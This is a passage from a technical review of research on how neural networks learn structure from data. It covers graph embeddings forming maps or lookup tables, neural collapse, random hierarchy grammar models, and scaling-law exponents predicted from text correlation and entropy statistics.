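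The explanation is incomplete. The proof assumes that the eigenvectors stay fixed throughout training, which the researchers observed but could not derive. More importantly, a model without a middle layer cannot store an ordinary lookup table. The theory therefore describes the map that forms but doesn't explain why a deeper network, which could use a table, forms a map at all. The researchers suspect that transformers combine the two kinds of memory, because transformers' maps are less tidy than those of the two-layer model.

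Deeper networks also pick up patterns like the last one in the table, in which neighbours have opposite signs. These patterns lower each node's score with itself, which is useful when no node is its own neighbour. When the researchers added an edge from each node to itself, these patterns mostly disappeared.

### The same edges, a different start

The clearest evidence that the learning procedure matters comes from experiments in which the researchers varied only the spread of the random starting embeddings, the learning rate and the weight decay. They trained the network with 512-number embeddings on a ring for 10,000 steps.

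| Spread of starting embeddings | Learning rate | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | None | Map |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | None | Weaker map |
| 1 | 0.0001 | None | Lookup table |
| 1 | 0.1 | None | More like a map |
| 1 | 0.0001 | Strong | More like a map, with zigzags |

To classify the results, the researchers modified the middle layer so that the network could use only the similarity of its embeddings, then checked whether every node's neighbours still outscored all other nodes. The first network in the table passed by a wide margin, and the third failed.

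The edges, the architecture and the loss were the same each time, so none of them can explain why one network learned a map and another learned a lookup table. The result resembles the earlier contrast between fixed features and feature learning, because embeddings that start large and move slowly hardly become organised. But Noroozizadeh and colleagues caution against equating the two, since learning a lookup table also requires large changes to the weights.

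The edges implied the distances all along, just as the clerk's list of roads implied the town map. This supports the view that training only extracts structure. But the lookup table contained the same edges, and networks restricted to it could not learn to find paths. The map created structure in the sense that it made the information usable, and the settings of the learning procedure determined which encoding the network learned.

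### Contexts with no next word in common

Nodes in a graph recur throughout the training data, but most long contexts in a corpus occur only once, each with a single next token. A well-known result about classifiers suggests that training on such data should even erase similarities in meaning.

Papyan, Han and Donoho described this effect, called neural collapse, in 2020. They studied image classifiers trained until the loss was close to zero, with equal numbers of examples for each label. All examples with the same label converged on a single vector, and the vectors for different labels spread out until every pair was the same distance apart, so an image of a car ended up as far from an image of a truck as from an image of a dog. With three labels, the vectors form an equilateral triangle, and with four they form a regular tetrahedron.

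If vectors have a fixed length, the symmetric arrangement gives a very low loss. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) compares it with a circle, which networks often use for modular addition. With many labels, the circle's loss is higher by about ln I₀(1/τ), where I₀ is a Bessel function and τ controls how strongly score differences affect the probabilities. For τ = 1, the gap is about 0.24 nats. So when a network has enough dimensions for either arrangement, the loss on the labels gives no reason to expect a circle.

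Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied how similarity in meaning could arise under these conditions. Each input had three tokens: a unique number, a shade such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle". The correct output was a single token for the colour and shape, such as "red circle". Two colours and four shapes gave eight labels, and there were 800 inputs. As output tokens, "red circle" and "red square" had no more in common than any other two labels, and no input had more than one label.

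The researchers measured the arrangement of the network's representations with a method from neuroscience called representational similarity analysis. For every pair of inputs, they recorded in a table the product of the two inputs' vectors in the network's last layer. They then correlated this table with two others. In the attribute table, a pair scored 2 for sharing both colour and shape, 1 for sharing only one and 0 for sharing neither. In the label table, a pair scored 1 for having the same label and 0 otherwise.

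Early in training, the networks closely matched the attribute table, and for some the correlation was close to 1. After 30 passes through the data, all red inputs were fairly similar to one another in the largest network, as were all circles. The match with the attribute table then declined, while the match with the label table kept rising. After 10,000 passes, the largest network was close to the symmetric arrangement.

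With eight equal groups, the two tables correlate at about 0.71, so a completely collapsed network would still match the attribute table fairly well. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs with different labels, which would show no variation under complete collapse. The match with the attributes again rose early and fell later.

The networks had one to eight layers and vectors of 4 to 64 numbers. Larger networks matched the attributes more closely at first and the labels more closely at the end. The early grouping was clearest in the networks with the most dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain it.

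Two more realistic artificial languages gave similar results. In one, the classes of the subject and verb together determined the class of the object, much as "the cat devoured the" makes "tuna" more likely than "cookie". In the other, the class of the last word depended on an earlier word whose position varied with the structure of the sentence. Here the early grouping took longer to appear, and traces of it remained after 10,000 passes. The narrowest networks, with vectors of 8 or 16 numbers, kept most of it. Depth made less difference than width in both languages.

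### How shared tokens produce shared vectors

Zhao and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model with no attention layers. It adds up the vectors of the tokens in an input, scales the sum to a length of 1 and compares the result with a vector for each label. In this version, each colour and each shape is a single token. They proved that, from a suitable random start, the first step of gradient descent moves the representations in proportion to

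I + mBᵀB,

where I is a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, m is the number of examples per label, and BᵀB counts the attributes that each pair of labels shares.

If there are five examples per label, the representation of a red circle moves 11 units towards the "red circle" label, 5 units towards each of "red square", "red triangle", "red star" and "blue circle", and not at all towards the other three labels. This happens because every red example uses the same vector for "red". A correction made for a red square changes that vector, and therefore the representation of every red circle.

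The unique number in each input later lets the model adjust each example separately. If training reaches the lowest possible loss, the representations are provably fully symmetric. This symmetry depends on scaling the sums to a length of 1. Without that step, the representations stay grouped by attribute even at the end of training. The final arrangement therefore depends on the network's design as well as on gradient descent.

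Someone who thinks training recovers existing order has a good reply here too, because the attributes were in the inputs from the beginning. The transformers had to learn that "dark red" and "light red" belong together, but both tokens occur with the four red labels and never with the blue ones. One could find this grouping from a small table of input tokens and labels, much as Harris grouped words by their surroundings. The contexts seem to have nothing in common only if one treats each as an indivisible unit.

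However, counting tokens doesn't explain the change over time. The table of tokens and labels stays the same throughout training, yet the network groups its inputs by attribute at the thirtieth pass and treats all the labels as equally different at the ten-thousandth. Both sets of distinctions are in the data, and the course of training determines which set organises the representations.

### From artificial tasks to text

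Zhao and colleagues observed the collapse after thousands of repetitions and have not yet tested training on a continuous supply of new examples. Language models normally train on most of their text only once or a few times, so the collapse may never occur in them. Ordinary text also contains many short contexts that recur with different continuations. A model may learn from these which words are similar and then apply those similarities to longer passages, which would make the early grouping depend less on gradient descent.

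The graph experiments are even further from natural language. Each node was a single token and each edge was just a pair of tokens, whereas a text may describe the same relationship in dozens of ways. Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that language models have had mixed success with questions that combine two stored facts, such as the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace. Even on artificial graphs, their transformers had much more difficulty generalising to entirely new branches when every node along the way had more than one possible next node.

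In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to recall facts closer to ordinary ones. Each of 4,096 imaginary subjects had up to 16 randomly chosen attributes, comparable to a person's birthplace or occupation. The transformer could memorise all the facts with 128 dimensions when its embeddings were trainable, but needed 512 for the largest set when they were frozen. The trained embedding of a subject was approximately a sum of vectors for its attributes, and the layer above selected the attribute being queried. When the researchers wrote an entirely new set of facts into the embeddings, the same layer could retrieve many of them without further training.

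Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for this structure in language models trained on real text. They fitted a linear map to predict the first token of the answer from a model's internal vector for the subject. On facts from Wikipedia that the models could already reproduce, the map was right 53 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. It worked best about three-quarters of the way through the network, so the layers seem to build much of this structure as they process the text.

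These results show that the answers are present in a usable form, but not that the models use them in the same way as the one-layer transformer does. They also leave the cause uncertain. The small graphs fitted easily into a lookup table, so a lack of space cannot explain their maps. But a language model has to store far more facts, so the savings that Ravfogel and colleagues measured could favour geometric storage regardless of any bias in gradient descent.

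## The hierarchical view: text as a tree of hidden choices

The hidden variables discussed so far, such as the time of year, affect words directly. In grammar, one choice leads to another before any word appears. In "The woman in the red coat closed the door", "she" can replace the first six words, but no single word can replace "coat closed the". The first six words therefore form a unit, which linguists call a noun phrase. It contains a smaller noun phrase, "the red coat". Units nest inside larger units, up to the whole sentence, which gives the sentence the shape of a tree.

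The tree also explains why the nearest word isn't always the most relevant. In "The keys to the cabinet are missing", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer.

In the 1950s, Chomsky described such trees with context-free grammars. Each rule replaces one symbol with a string of symbols, regardless of the symbols around it. One rule might turn "sentence" into "noun phrase, verb phrase", and another might turn "noun phrase" into "article, noun". Applying rules until only words remain produces a sentence. If each rule has a probability, the grammar can generate a corpus, and every sentence in it results from a series of choices that the reader never sees.

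According to the hierarchical view, a network learns by uncovering these choices, starting with those closest to the words. Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and their colleagues wanted to calculate how much data this takes, which required a grammar far simpler than English.

### A language with random rules

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, in which a generator builds each string from a label at the top of a tree. The label has m alternative expansions, each an ordered group of s symbols from the level below, and the generator picks one at random. It then does the same for each of those symbols. After L rounds, it has a string of s^L tokens. Every level has its own vocabulary of v symbols.

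The researchers draw the rules at random once and use them for the whole data set. No two symbols may share an expansion, so a group of s tokens has exactly one possible parent. The m expansions of the same symbol are called synonyms, because exchanging them changes nothing higher up the tree. The network has to work out the label from the tokens.

Take a small grammar with eight labels, v = 8, m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3. A label turns into two symbols, then four, then eight tokens. On the way, the generator expands 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 symbols, each in one of four ways, so every label has 4⁷ = 16,384 possible strings. The eight labels together have 131,072. With c labels and strings of d tokens, the general formula is

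number of strings = c × m^((d−1)/(s−1)).

The grammar itself fits in only 576 bits, because it has 96 rules and each specifies one of 64 possible pairs.

### Grouping pairs that behave alike

Suppose a hidden symbol K can expand into the token pairs ab, cf, da or gg, and K produces the first two tokens in 25 per cent of the strings with label 1 and 6.25 per cent of those with label 2. The generator picks the four expansions with equal probability, whatever the label, so each pair begins 6.25 per cent of the strings with label 1 and about 1.6 per cent of those with label 2. The four pairs also have matching frequencies for each of the other six labels. Pairs from a different hidden symbol will almost always have a different set of frequencies.

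A learner can therefore count how often each pair occurs with each label, group the pairs whose frequencies match, and replace each pair with a symbol for its group. This reduces eight tokens to four symbols, and repeating the procedure reduces four symbols to two, then two to the label. Harris grouped words by their surroundings in much the same way, but here the groups are used as input to the next round of grouping.

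The counts have to be accurate enough to tell the groups apart. A label can produce its first pair in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways, spread over 32 possible pairs, which makes two ways per pair on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies by about √2, or 71 per cent of the average. This variation is the signal that distinguishes one hidden symbol from another. In a training set of P strings, a given pair begins the strings of a given label about P/(8 × 32) times, and the relative sampling error is one divided by the square root of that number. Signal and error are equal when P/(8 × 32) = 2, so P = 512. In general,

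m^L/(mv) = P/(cmv), which gives P = c × m^L.

The vocabulary size cancels out. For the small grammar, the formula gives 8 × 4³ = 512 examples, or 0.4 per cent of all possible strings. A fourth level raises the requirement to 2,048 examples and the number of possible strings to 8.6 billion.

To check the formula, Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks, in which each layer combines neighbouring positions, and recorded how many examples the networks needed to bring the error below a tenth of that from guessing. The results followed c × m^L closely across various vocabulary sizes, numbers of synonyms and depths. The derivation assumes that m is large, so 512 is a rough estimate rather than an exact threshold.

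The trained networks also represented synonyms as the theory predicts. With enough training data, the second layer became insensitive to exchanging synonyms at the lowest level, the third layer to exchanging them at the next level, and so on. This took about the same amount of data for all levels, because grouping the tokens is the hardest step. Symbols higher in the tree are easier to group because they are closer to the label and correlate with it more strongly. The researchers also showed that, in a simplified network that receives only one pair, a single step of gradient descent gives synonyms the same internal representation. The only property of the pair that affects this step is how often it occurs with each label, and that is the same for all its synonyms.

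### What shallow networks lack

Networks with only one hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the total number of strings. Such a network has no later layer to combine the groups it finds, so it must map the whole string to the label almost directly. Similar strings help little, because changing one token can change the label. According to *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026), the conjectured requirement for shallow networks grows as m^(s^L). For the small grammar, that is 4⁸ = 65,536 examples, or half of all the strings.

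Depth was necessary in these experiments but not sufficient. Deep networks did as badly as shallow ones when trained in the fixed-feature regime, where the internal features hardly move from their random starting values. They also did as badly when trained on a modified grammar whose rules made each group of symbols equally common with every label. Even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible strings, the networks trained on this grammar did little better than guessing.

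Ren and colleagues proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the original kind of grammar from roughly m^L examples when gradient descent trains it one layer at a time. The rules need not be random, but the label must correlate with the lower levels, and different hidden symbols must leave distinguishable traces. No one has yet proved that shallow networks need exponentially more data. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely obtained a related result for residual networks, whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it. That result assumes the training data include simple labels as well as the complicated ones that depend on them.

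### Predicting the last token

A language model receives no labels, so Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, used the last token of the string as the label. Two pairs with the same parent have the same correlations with the last token, so a network can still group them, but these correlations weaken as the pairs get farther from the last token in the tree.

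Let ℓ be the number of levels between the last token and the lowest symbol that it shares with an earlier token. Let f = m/v^(s−1), the fraction of possible groups that the grammar uses. The typical correlation between the two tokens is then

√[(1 − f)/(v³ m^(2ℓ−1))],

and the sampling noise in P examples is 1/√(v²P). The correlation rises above the noise at about

P = v × m^(2ℓ−1)/(1 − f).

Apart from the last factor, this counts the choices that determine the two tokens. There are v possibilities for the shared symbol, m for its expansion, and m on each of the two branches at every level below.

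In the small grammar, f is one half. The table lists the predicted thresholds and the paper's estimate of the average number of last tokens that remain possible for a model that uses all the context available at that stage.

| Level reached | Earlier tokens in use | Examples needed | Possible last tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 64 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1,024 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 7 | 16,384 | 2.2 |

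Learning each level takes m² = 16 times as much data as learning the one before, so the loss should fall in steps that are spaced further and further apart. This still takes far less data than memorising whole contexts would. In a four-level version of the grammar, learning the last level would take about 262,000 examples, compared with 8.6 billion possible strings.

Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on a larger grammar with v = 32, m = 8 and three levels. The formula gives thresholds of about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million examples for this grammar, and the loss fell in steps near these values. When they shortened the context, the loss stopped falling after the last step that the remaining tokens could support.

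They also examined what convolutional networks represented when trained on a four-level grammar. In one test, they replaced a hidden symbol and regenerated the tokens below it. In another, they kept the symbol but expanded it differently. Once the training set had passed the relevant threshold, the internal vectors above that symbol still changed in the first test but hardly changed in the second. The vectors had come to represent the hidden symbol rather than the particular tokens that expressed it.

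With many levels, the steps blend into a smooth curve. Every new level requires m² times as much data and multiplies the remaining excess loss by f, so the excess is proportional to P^(ln f/(2 ln m)). For the small grammar, the scaling exponent is −1/4, so 16 times as much data halves the excess. Cagnetta and Wyart conjectured that the amount of data also limits how much context a model can use in real text, and found support for this in Shakespeare and Wikipedia.

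### Transformers and convolutional networks

These thresholds also depend on the network. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with convolutional networks whose layers matched the tree. To recover hidden symbols ℓ levels above the tokens, the theory requires about

v × m^(2ℓ+1)/(1 − f) examples for a transformer, and
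v × m^(ℓ+2)/(1 − f) for a convolutional network.

The two formulas agree for the first level and then diverge. A convolutional network applies the same small filter to every group of tokens. Once it has learned to recognise synonyms near the end of the string, where correlations with the last token are strongest, it can recognise them everywhere. It can then use the last token's correlations with distant hidden symbols, which are stronger than its correlations with distant tokens. A transformer's attention can connect any two positions, so it has to learn from the data which tokens belong together.

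The scaling exponent should therefore be twice as large for convolutional networks as for transformers. For a grammar with v = 16 and m = 4, the excess loss should fall as 1/√P in transformers and as 1/P in convolutional networks, and the measured curves agreed well with both predictions. Training a transformer with the same optimiser as the convolutional network delayed its progress but didn't change the exponent.

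A third kind of network, with the local connections of a convolutional network but separate weights at each position, kept pace with the convolutional network for the first two steps, then slowed to the transformer's rate. Reusing weights therefore accounts for most of the convolutional network's advantage at the higher levels. The comparison favours convolutional networks in one respect, because their filters were exactly as wide as the groups in the grammar. No one knows the right filter width for English, where phrases vary in length.

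### Predicting hidden symbols instead of tokens

The choice of training target can matter even more than the choice of network. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, May 2026) analyses networks that learn to predict their own internal representations. A model that predicts tokens has to relate symbols higher and higher in the tree to a token at the bottom, and each rule between them weakens the correlation. A model that predicts its own representations can use a level it has already recovered as the target when learning the next, so the distance in the tree is always three rules, however high the level.

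The researchers proved that a clustering algorithm of this kind can recover every level below the label from about v × m³ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Predicting tokens takes about v × m^(L+1) examples. With v = 8 and m = 4, a ten-level grammar would need about 500 examples for clustering and 34 million for token prediction.

They then tested whether neural networks could do the same. One network was a stack of modules, each predicting and grouping the output of the module below. Another used data2vec, an existing training method with a teacher and a student network. The student receives a string with some tokens hidden and predicts the teacher's internal vectors at those positions. At first, these vectors represent little more than the tokens. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, so as the student learns to group synonyms, the teacher's vectors begin to represent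 hidden symbols, which gives the student a more abstract target.

If the theory is right, the number of examples should grow as m³. The fitted exponents were 3.1 for the clustering algorithm, 2.9 for the stack and 2.8 for data2vec, all within their margins of error of 3. Transformers of the same size trained to predict hidden tokens followed the formula that requires more examples. The theoretical explanation for data2vec assumes that gradient descent picks up any correlation that rises above the noise, which the researchers have not proved. They also haven't compared the two training targets on real text.

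### One hierarchy at many prices

The table compares ways of recovering the hidden levels of a four-level grammar with v = 8 and m = 4. It leaves out constant factors, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| Method | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising whole strings | v × m¹⁵ | 8.6 billion |
| Transformer predicting the last token | v × m⁷ | 131,000 |
| Convolutional network predicting the last token | v × m⁵ | 8,200 |
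| Network predicting its own representations | v × m³ | 500 |

The hierarchy is the same in every row and belongs to the generating process. A network that represents the hidden symbols has added no information about that process, which fits the view that training recovers existing order. But whether a learner can recover the hierarchy from a realistic amount of data depends on its depth, connections and training target, and on whether its features can change.

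The modified grammar without correlations is the clearest example. Its rules form a tree like the original's, and an observer with unlimited time could work them out from enough strings. But the deep networks in the experiment could not distinguish the labels from random ones, much as no fast test can distinguish a pseudorandom generator's output from random bits. A network can therefore use a hierarchy in the source only if the hierarchy leaves traces in simple statistics.

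Because the network has to infer the higher levels of the tree from the tokens, it also creates a usable form of the hierarchy, in the same sense that the networks that learned to infer missing information about cellular automata did.

### When the tree changes shape

In the random hierarchy model, the first two tokens always share a parent, so a network never has to infer where a phrase begins. Readers of English do have to infer this, and they can get it wrong. In "The complex houses soldiers", they may read "The complex houses" as a noun phrase before realizing that "houses" is the verb.

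Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) addressed this objection in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*. In their grammars, each symbol expands into two or three others, so strings can have many lengths and shapes. The tokens "ab" may be a complete phrase, the beginning of "abc", or the end of one phrase and the start of the next.

They showed that averages over many strings can resolve this ambiguity. Pairs that form a phrase correlate with the label more strongly than pairs that are adjacent by accident. For groups of three, the learner first subtracts the correlations due to the pairs inside them. It can then mark every stretch of text that might be a phrase and repeat the process one level up. Some of the marks are wrong, but their effect on the averages is negligible when the vocabulary is large. The predicted number of examples is

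P = (p²/2)^(1−L) × v × m₃ × m₂^(L−1),

where p is the probability that a symbol expands into a pair, and m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of two-part and three-part expansions per symbol.

This formula predicts that the requirement grows as v² for grammars with few rules, and as v⁵ for three-level grammars that use a quarter of all possible groups. Convolutional networks matched both predictions. Transformers matched the first, but the researchers didn't test them on the second. A network with separate filters for pairs and triples scaled the same way as a transformer but needed far fewer examples.

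The theory covers identifying a label, but not yet predicting the next token. It also requires all the tokens to be at the same depth in the tree. That excludes recursion, as in "the friend of the sister of the mayor", where one noun phrase contains a second, which contains a third.

Transformers can handle complex grammars, though the theory doesn't yet establish how much data they need. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) describes experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 on grammars with strings of up to 729 tokens. The network generated grammatical strings almost without error, and some of its attention heads gathered information from the parts of a phrase to represent the whole.

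A network trained on hierarchically structured text won't necessarily learn the hierarchy. Cagnetta and Wyart cite experiments in which the training data fit both a hierarchical rule and a simpler one, and neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the hierarchical rule. In the random hierarchy model, a network can't do well on new strings without using the tree, so the model provides little evidence about which rule a network would learn from text that allows both. The model also leaves out constructions, found in some languages, that context-free rules can't describe.

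### When some rules are more common than others

The original model uses all expansions of a symbol equally often, whereas a few words and constructions make up much of ordinary text. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, made the expansions at one level follow Zipf's law. The k-th most common expansion had a probability proportional to k^−(1+a), so probability fell faster with rank when a was larger.

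For identifying labels, this made the error eventually fall as P^(−a/(1+a)) instead of dropping suddenly, because rare rules took longer to learn. For predicting the last token, uneven frequencies changed the final loss and the details of the curve but not the scaling exponent. In a grammar with v = 32 and m = 8, the exponent should be −1/3 for any distribution. Transformers matched this prediction even in the extreme case where each symbol at the lowest level had only one expansion. The result supports the claim that the hierarchy determines how fast next-token prediction improves, at least when only one level has uneven frequencies.

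The number of likely rules can affect learning more strongly. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, November 2026) studies grammars in which any symbol can expand into any pair, with random probabilities. Each symbol has many likely expansions in a dense grammar and only a handful in a sparse one. The researchers trained transformers to predict the last of four tokens in a two-level tree, and varied the vocabulary size V.

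| Grammar | What the network learns to use | Training time grows as | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | The third token | V | 1.00 |
| Dense | The first two tokens as well | V³ | 3.04 |
| Sparse | All three tokens at once | √V | 0.44 |

With a dense grammar and 48 symbols, the loss plateaued between the two stages while training time grew roughly a thousandfold. With a sparse grammar, there was no plateau, even though the tree was the same. Data can therefore have a hierarchy even when the learning curve has no steps.

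The time to the first stage is not evidence of a hierarchy either, because Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta found the same growth, V for dense grammars and √V for sparse ones, in a one-level language with just two tokens. They derived both rates for a simple table of scores trained with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. Plain gradient descent would give V² and V instead. They have not yet derived the V³ growth of the second stage, which does involve the upper level of the tree.

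### Where meaning would come in

The symbols of the random hierarchy model have no meaning, which is a possible objection to using it as a model of language. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) partly answer this objection in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*. They built pairs of artificial languages that share the upper levels of the tree but have different rules and symbols lower down. Two strings count as translations of each other if they have the same upper tree. The shared part represents the content of a sentence, and the rest represents how each language expresses it.

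The best possible predictor for such data first passes information up the tree from the tokens it has received, then back down to the next token. If a network's layers carry out these steps in order, the early and late layers should be specific to one language, and translations should have the most similar representations in the middle layers. Doshi and colleagues found this pattern in transformers trained on the artificial languages, and in OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, when they compared its representations of English and Polish sentences. Even two networks trained separately, one on each artificial language, had similar middle layers.

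The researchers also tested another prediction of the theory on existing language models. Each layer carries much of what the previous layer contained, including details of the particular language. Subtracting the part that a linear formula can predict from the previous layer should therefore leave mostly what the current layer computed, and make translations look more alike. Translations did look more alike after the subtraction, both in the artificial languages and in pretrained models.

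This is good evidence that separating shared content from its expression captures something about real language models. But "content" here means only what two strings have in common when one translates the other. In the hierarchical model, the upper symbols refer to nothing outside the language, and no string is true or false. The model can explain why an English sentence and its Polish translation have similar representations, but not how either sentence conveys facts about the world.

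## Whether text statistics fix how fast models learn

Researchers can calculate how much data a network needs to learn an artificial language because they wrote its rules. No one has a complete set of rules for English, but if a language model only extracts what its training text contains, measurements of that text should still be enough to predict how quickly the loss falls.

Over a wide range, the part of the loss that more data can remove is roughly proportional to P^(−α), where P is the number of training tokens. Researchers call such a relation a neural scaling law, and α is its scaling exponent. Developers use these laws to plan large training runs, and Finzi and colleagues used one to estimate the epiplexity of a trillion tokens. Researchers usually find α by training many models and fitting a curve to their losses. In 2026, Cagnetta and colleagues proposed a theory for calculating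 it from two statistics of the text. The theory concerns regularities in the corpus and how well a model predicts them, so we could not infer how the network represents those regularities from even a correct value of α.

### From correlations to a learning curve

The first statistic measures how strongly tokens depend on each other at a distance. For tokens μ and ν that are n places apart, the correlation is

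C(n) = P(μ, then ν n places later) − P(μ)P(ν).

Doing this for every pair of tokens gives a table for each distance n. The table's largest singular value measures the strength of its strongest pattern. Cagnetta and colleagues found that this strength falls approximately as a power of the distance, n^(−β).

A model has only a sample of text to learn from, and in a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P. A real correlation stands out from this noise only if

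n^(−β) > constant/√P, which means P > constant × n^(2β).

Solving for n gives the greatest distance at which the model can detect a dependence:

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

This is the prediction horizon. The model still receives tokens beyond it, but hasn't had enough data to learn how to use them. The same comparison of signal and noise gave the thresholds in the random hierarchy model, but here the correlations come from real text.

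The second statistic measures how much a longer context helps. The conditional entropy Hₙ, the lowest loss possible with n tokens of context, falls as

Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ),

where H∞ is the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited context. This idea goes back to Claude Shannon, who asked people to guess the next character in English text. As Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, recount, Shannon thought the uncertainty levelled off after about 100 characters. Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that the same results fitted a continuing decline, in proportion to 1/√n.

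Now suppose that a model makes perfect use of the tokens within its horizon and no use of the others. Its loss is then the conditional entropy at the horizon, and

L(P) − H∞ ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

The scaling exponent is therefore γ/(2β). If β is large, correlations fade quickly with distance, so the horizon grows slowly. A larger γ means that each extension of the horizon removes more uncertainty.

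Real models don't use the tokens within the horizon perfectly, so the derivation must also account for the loss this adds. The nth token back can lower the loss by at most Hₙ₋₁ − Hₙ, which is proportional to n^(−γ−1). Suppose that once the model has enough data to detect that token's influence, the share of this benefit it still misses shrinks as (n^(2β)/P)^δ. Summing the missed benefit over the horizon gives a second contribution to the loss. If δ is larger than γ/(2β), this contribution falls at the same rate as the first, and the formula holds. If δ is smaller, the loss falls only as P^(−δ), a rate that depends on the learner rather than on the text statistics.

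Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks, fixed-feature methods and models that count word sequences to be in the slower group. The theory does not derive δ for transformers, so whether a given architecture learns fast enough has to be tested by experiment. Outside language, *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reports data exponents from 0.31 to 0.75 for four architectures that predict forces between atoms. Text statistics could therefore fix the exponent for one class of learners but not for all.

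### Tests on stories and encyclopedia articles

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, the collection of simple children's stories, and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They obtained β by counting pairs of tokens, and γ from the losses of trained models at each context length. They fitted γ only to the short contexts, where the losses had settled onto a stable curve.

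| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β, from correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ, from conditional entropy | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Exponent fitted to the first eight points of the learning curve | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

For TinyStories, the predicted exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88) = 0.185. Doubling the data multiplies the excess loss by 2^(−0.185), a cut of about 12 per cent. Ten times as much data lengthens the horizon by a factor of 10^(1/1.76), or about 3.7, and cuts the excess loss by 35 per cent. Halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much data. For WikiText, doubling the data cuts the excess loss by only 9 per cent, and halving it takes about 136 times as much data.

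The fitted exponents agree with the predictions, and the theory correctly predicts that the loss falls faster on TinyStories than on WikiText. But two corpora are a small sample, and the range for WikiText is wide. Correlations in WikiText fall in two stages, and the researchers used only the first, up to a distance of 32 tokens. On TinyStories, the agreement weakens when the fit includes larger data sets. The fitted exponent is between 0.177 and 0.195 with five points, but between 0.149 and 0.175 with twelve, which barely overlaps the prediction. The theory does allow for a slowdown once the horizon approaches the longest context the model can accept.

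A more demanding test uses a separate learning curve for each context length. If the theory is right, these curves have the same shape and differ only in scale. On TinyStories, a model should need about 11 times (4^1.76) as much data to reach a given stage with 16 tokens of context as with 4, and its loss at that stage should be lower by a factor of about 1.6 (4^0.325). When Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled the curves this way, the curves fell onto a single one. The match became visibly worse when the researchers moved β outside its error range, or γ outside the range from 0.31 to 0.34.

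Most of the models were 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers with about 98 million parameters and one of two methods of encoding position. For WikiText, the researchers also tried models with up to 600 million parameters. On TinyStories, they repeated the test with small versions of LLaMA, Meta's open language model. The LLaMA curves matched best with a β of about 0.65, well below the measured value. That β would predict an exponent of 0.25, but the overall learning curve was compatible with 0.185. No single value of β fits both LLaMA results, and the researchers don't explain why.

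They also checked the assumption that learning within the horizon is fast. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the GPT-2-style model's loss approached its final value faster than P^(−0.185) in every case. This supports the assumption for that model, but only for these short contexts.

One could also object that γ doesn't measure the text alone, since it comes from trained networks. The researchers reply that different networks gave nearly the same value. The entropy curves also agreed with those from Mamba, a network without attention, and from infini-gram, which predicts by looking up matching passages in the corpus. In 2016, Takahira and colleagues used data compression instead of neural networks, mostly on news articles, and found a value of 0.23. With WikiText's β, that would give a scaling exponent of 0.12, within the error range of the prediction.

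### Beyond a few tens of tokens

In all these experiments, the horizon reached only a few tens of tokens, which is enough for much of syntax but not for following an argument or a plot. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. If β stayed at 0.88, extending the horizon from 30 tokens to 3,000 would take about 3,300 times as much data.

The exponents probably don't stay the same over such distances. Scheibner and colleagues used existing language models to measure how uncertainty falls over contexts of up to about 10,000 characters. On web pages and Wikipedia, it kept falling, but more slowly than shorter contexts would suggest. On poetry, it seemed to level off. Correlations in web text also persisted over thousands of characters and faded very slowly. A slower fall in entropy would lower the scaling exponent, while more persistent correlations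 would raise it, so the net effect at long range is unknown. Cagnetta and colleagues also point out that the models were trained on different corpora from the test text, so their losses need not converge to its true entropy.

The fall in entropy can also have more than one cause. A word may depend directly on another word thousands of characters earlier, or a longer passage may give the reader a better idea of the topic and style. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fits most of these long-range curves with a theory of the second kind, in which a longer context reduces uncertainty about the grammar that generated the text. Since γ measures how much the context helps but not what a model has to infer from it, its value doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

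### Power laws from random graphs

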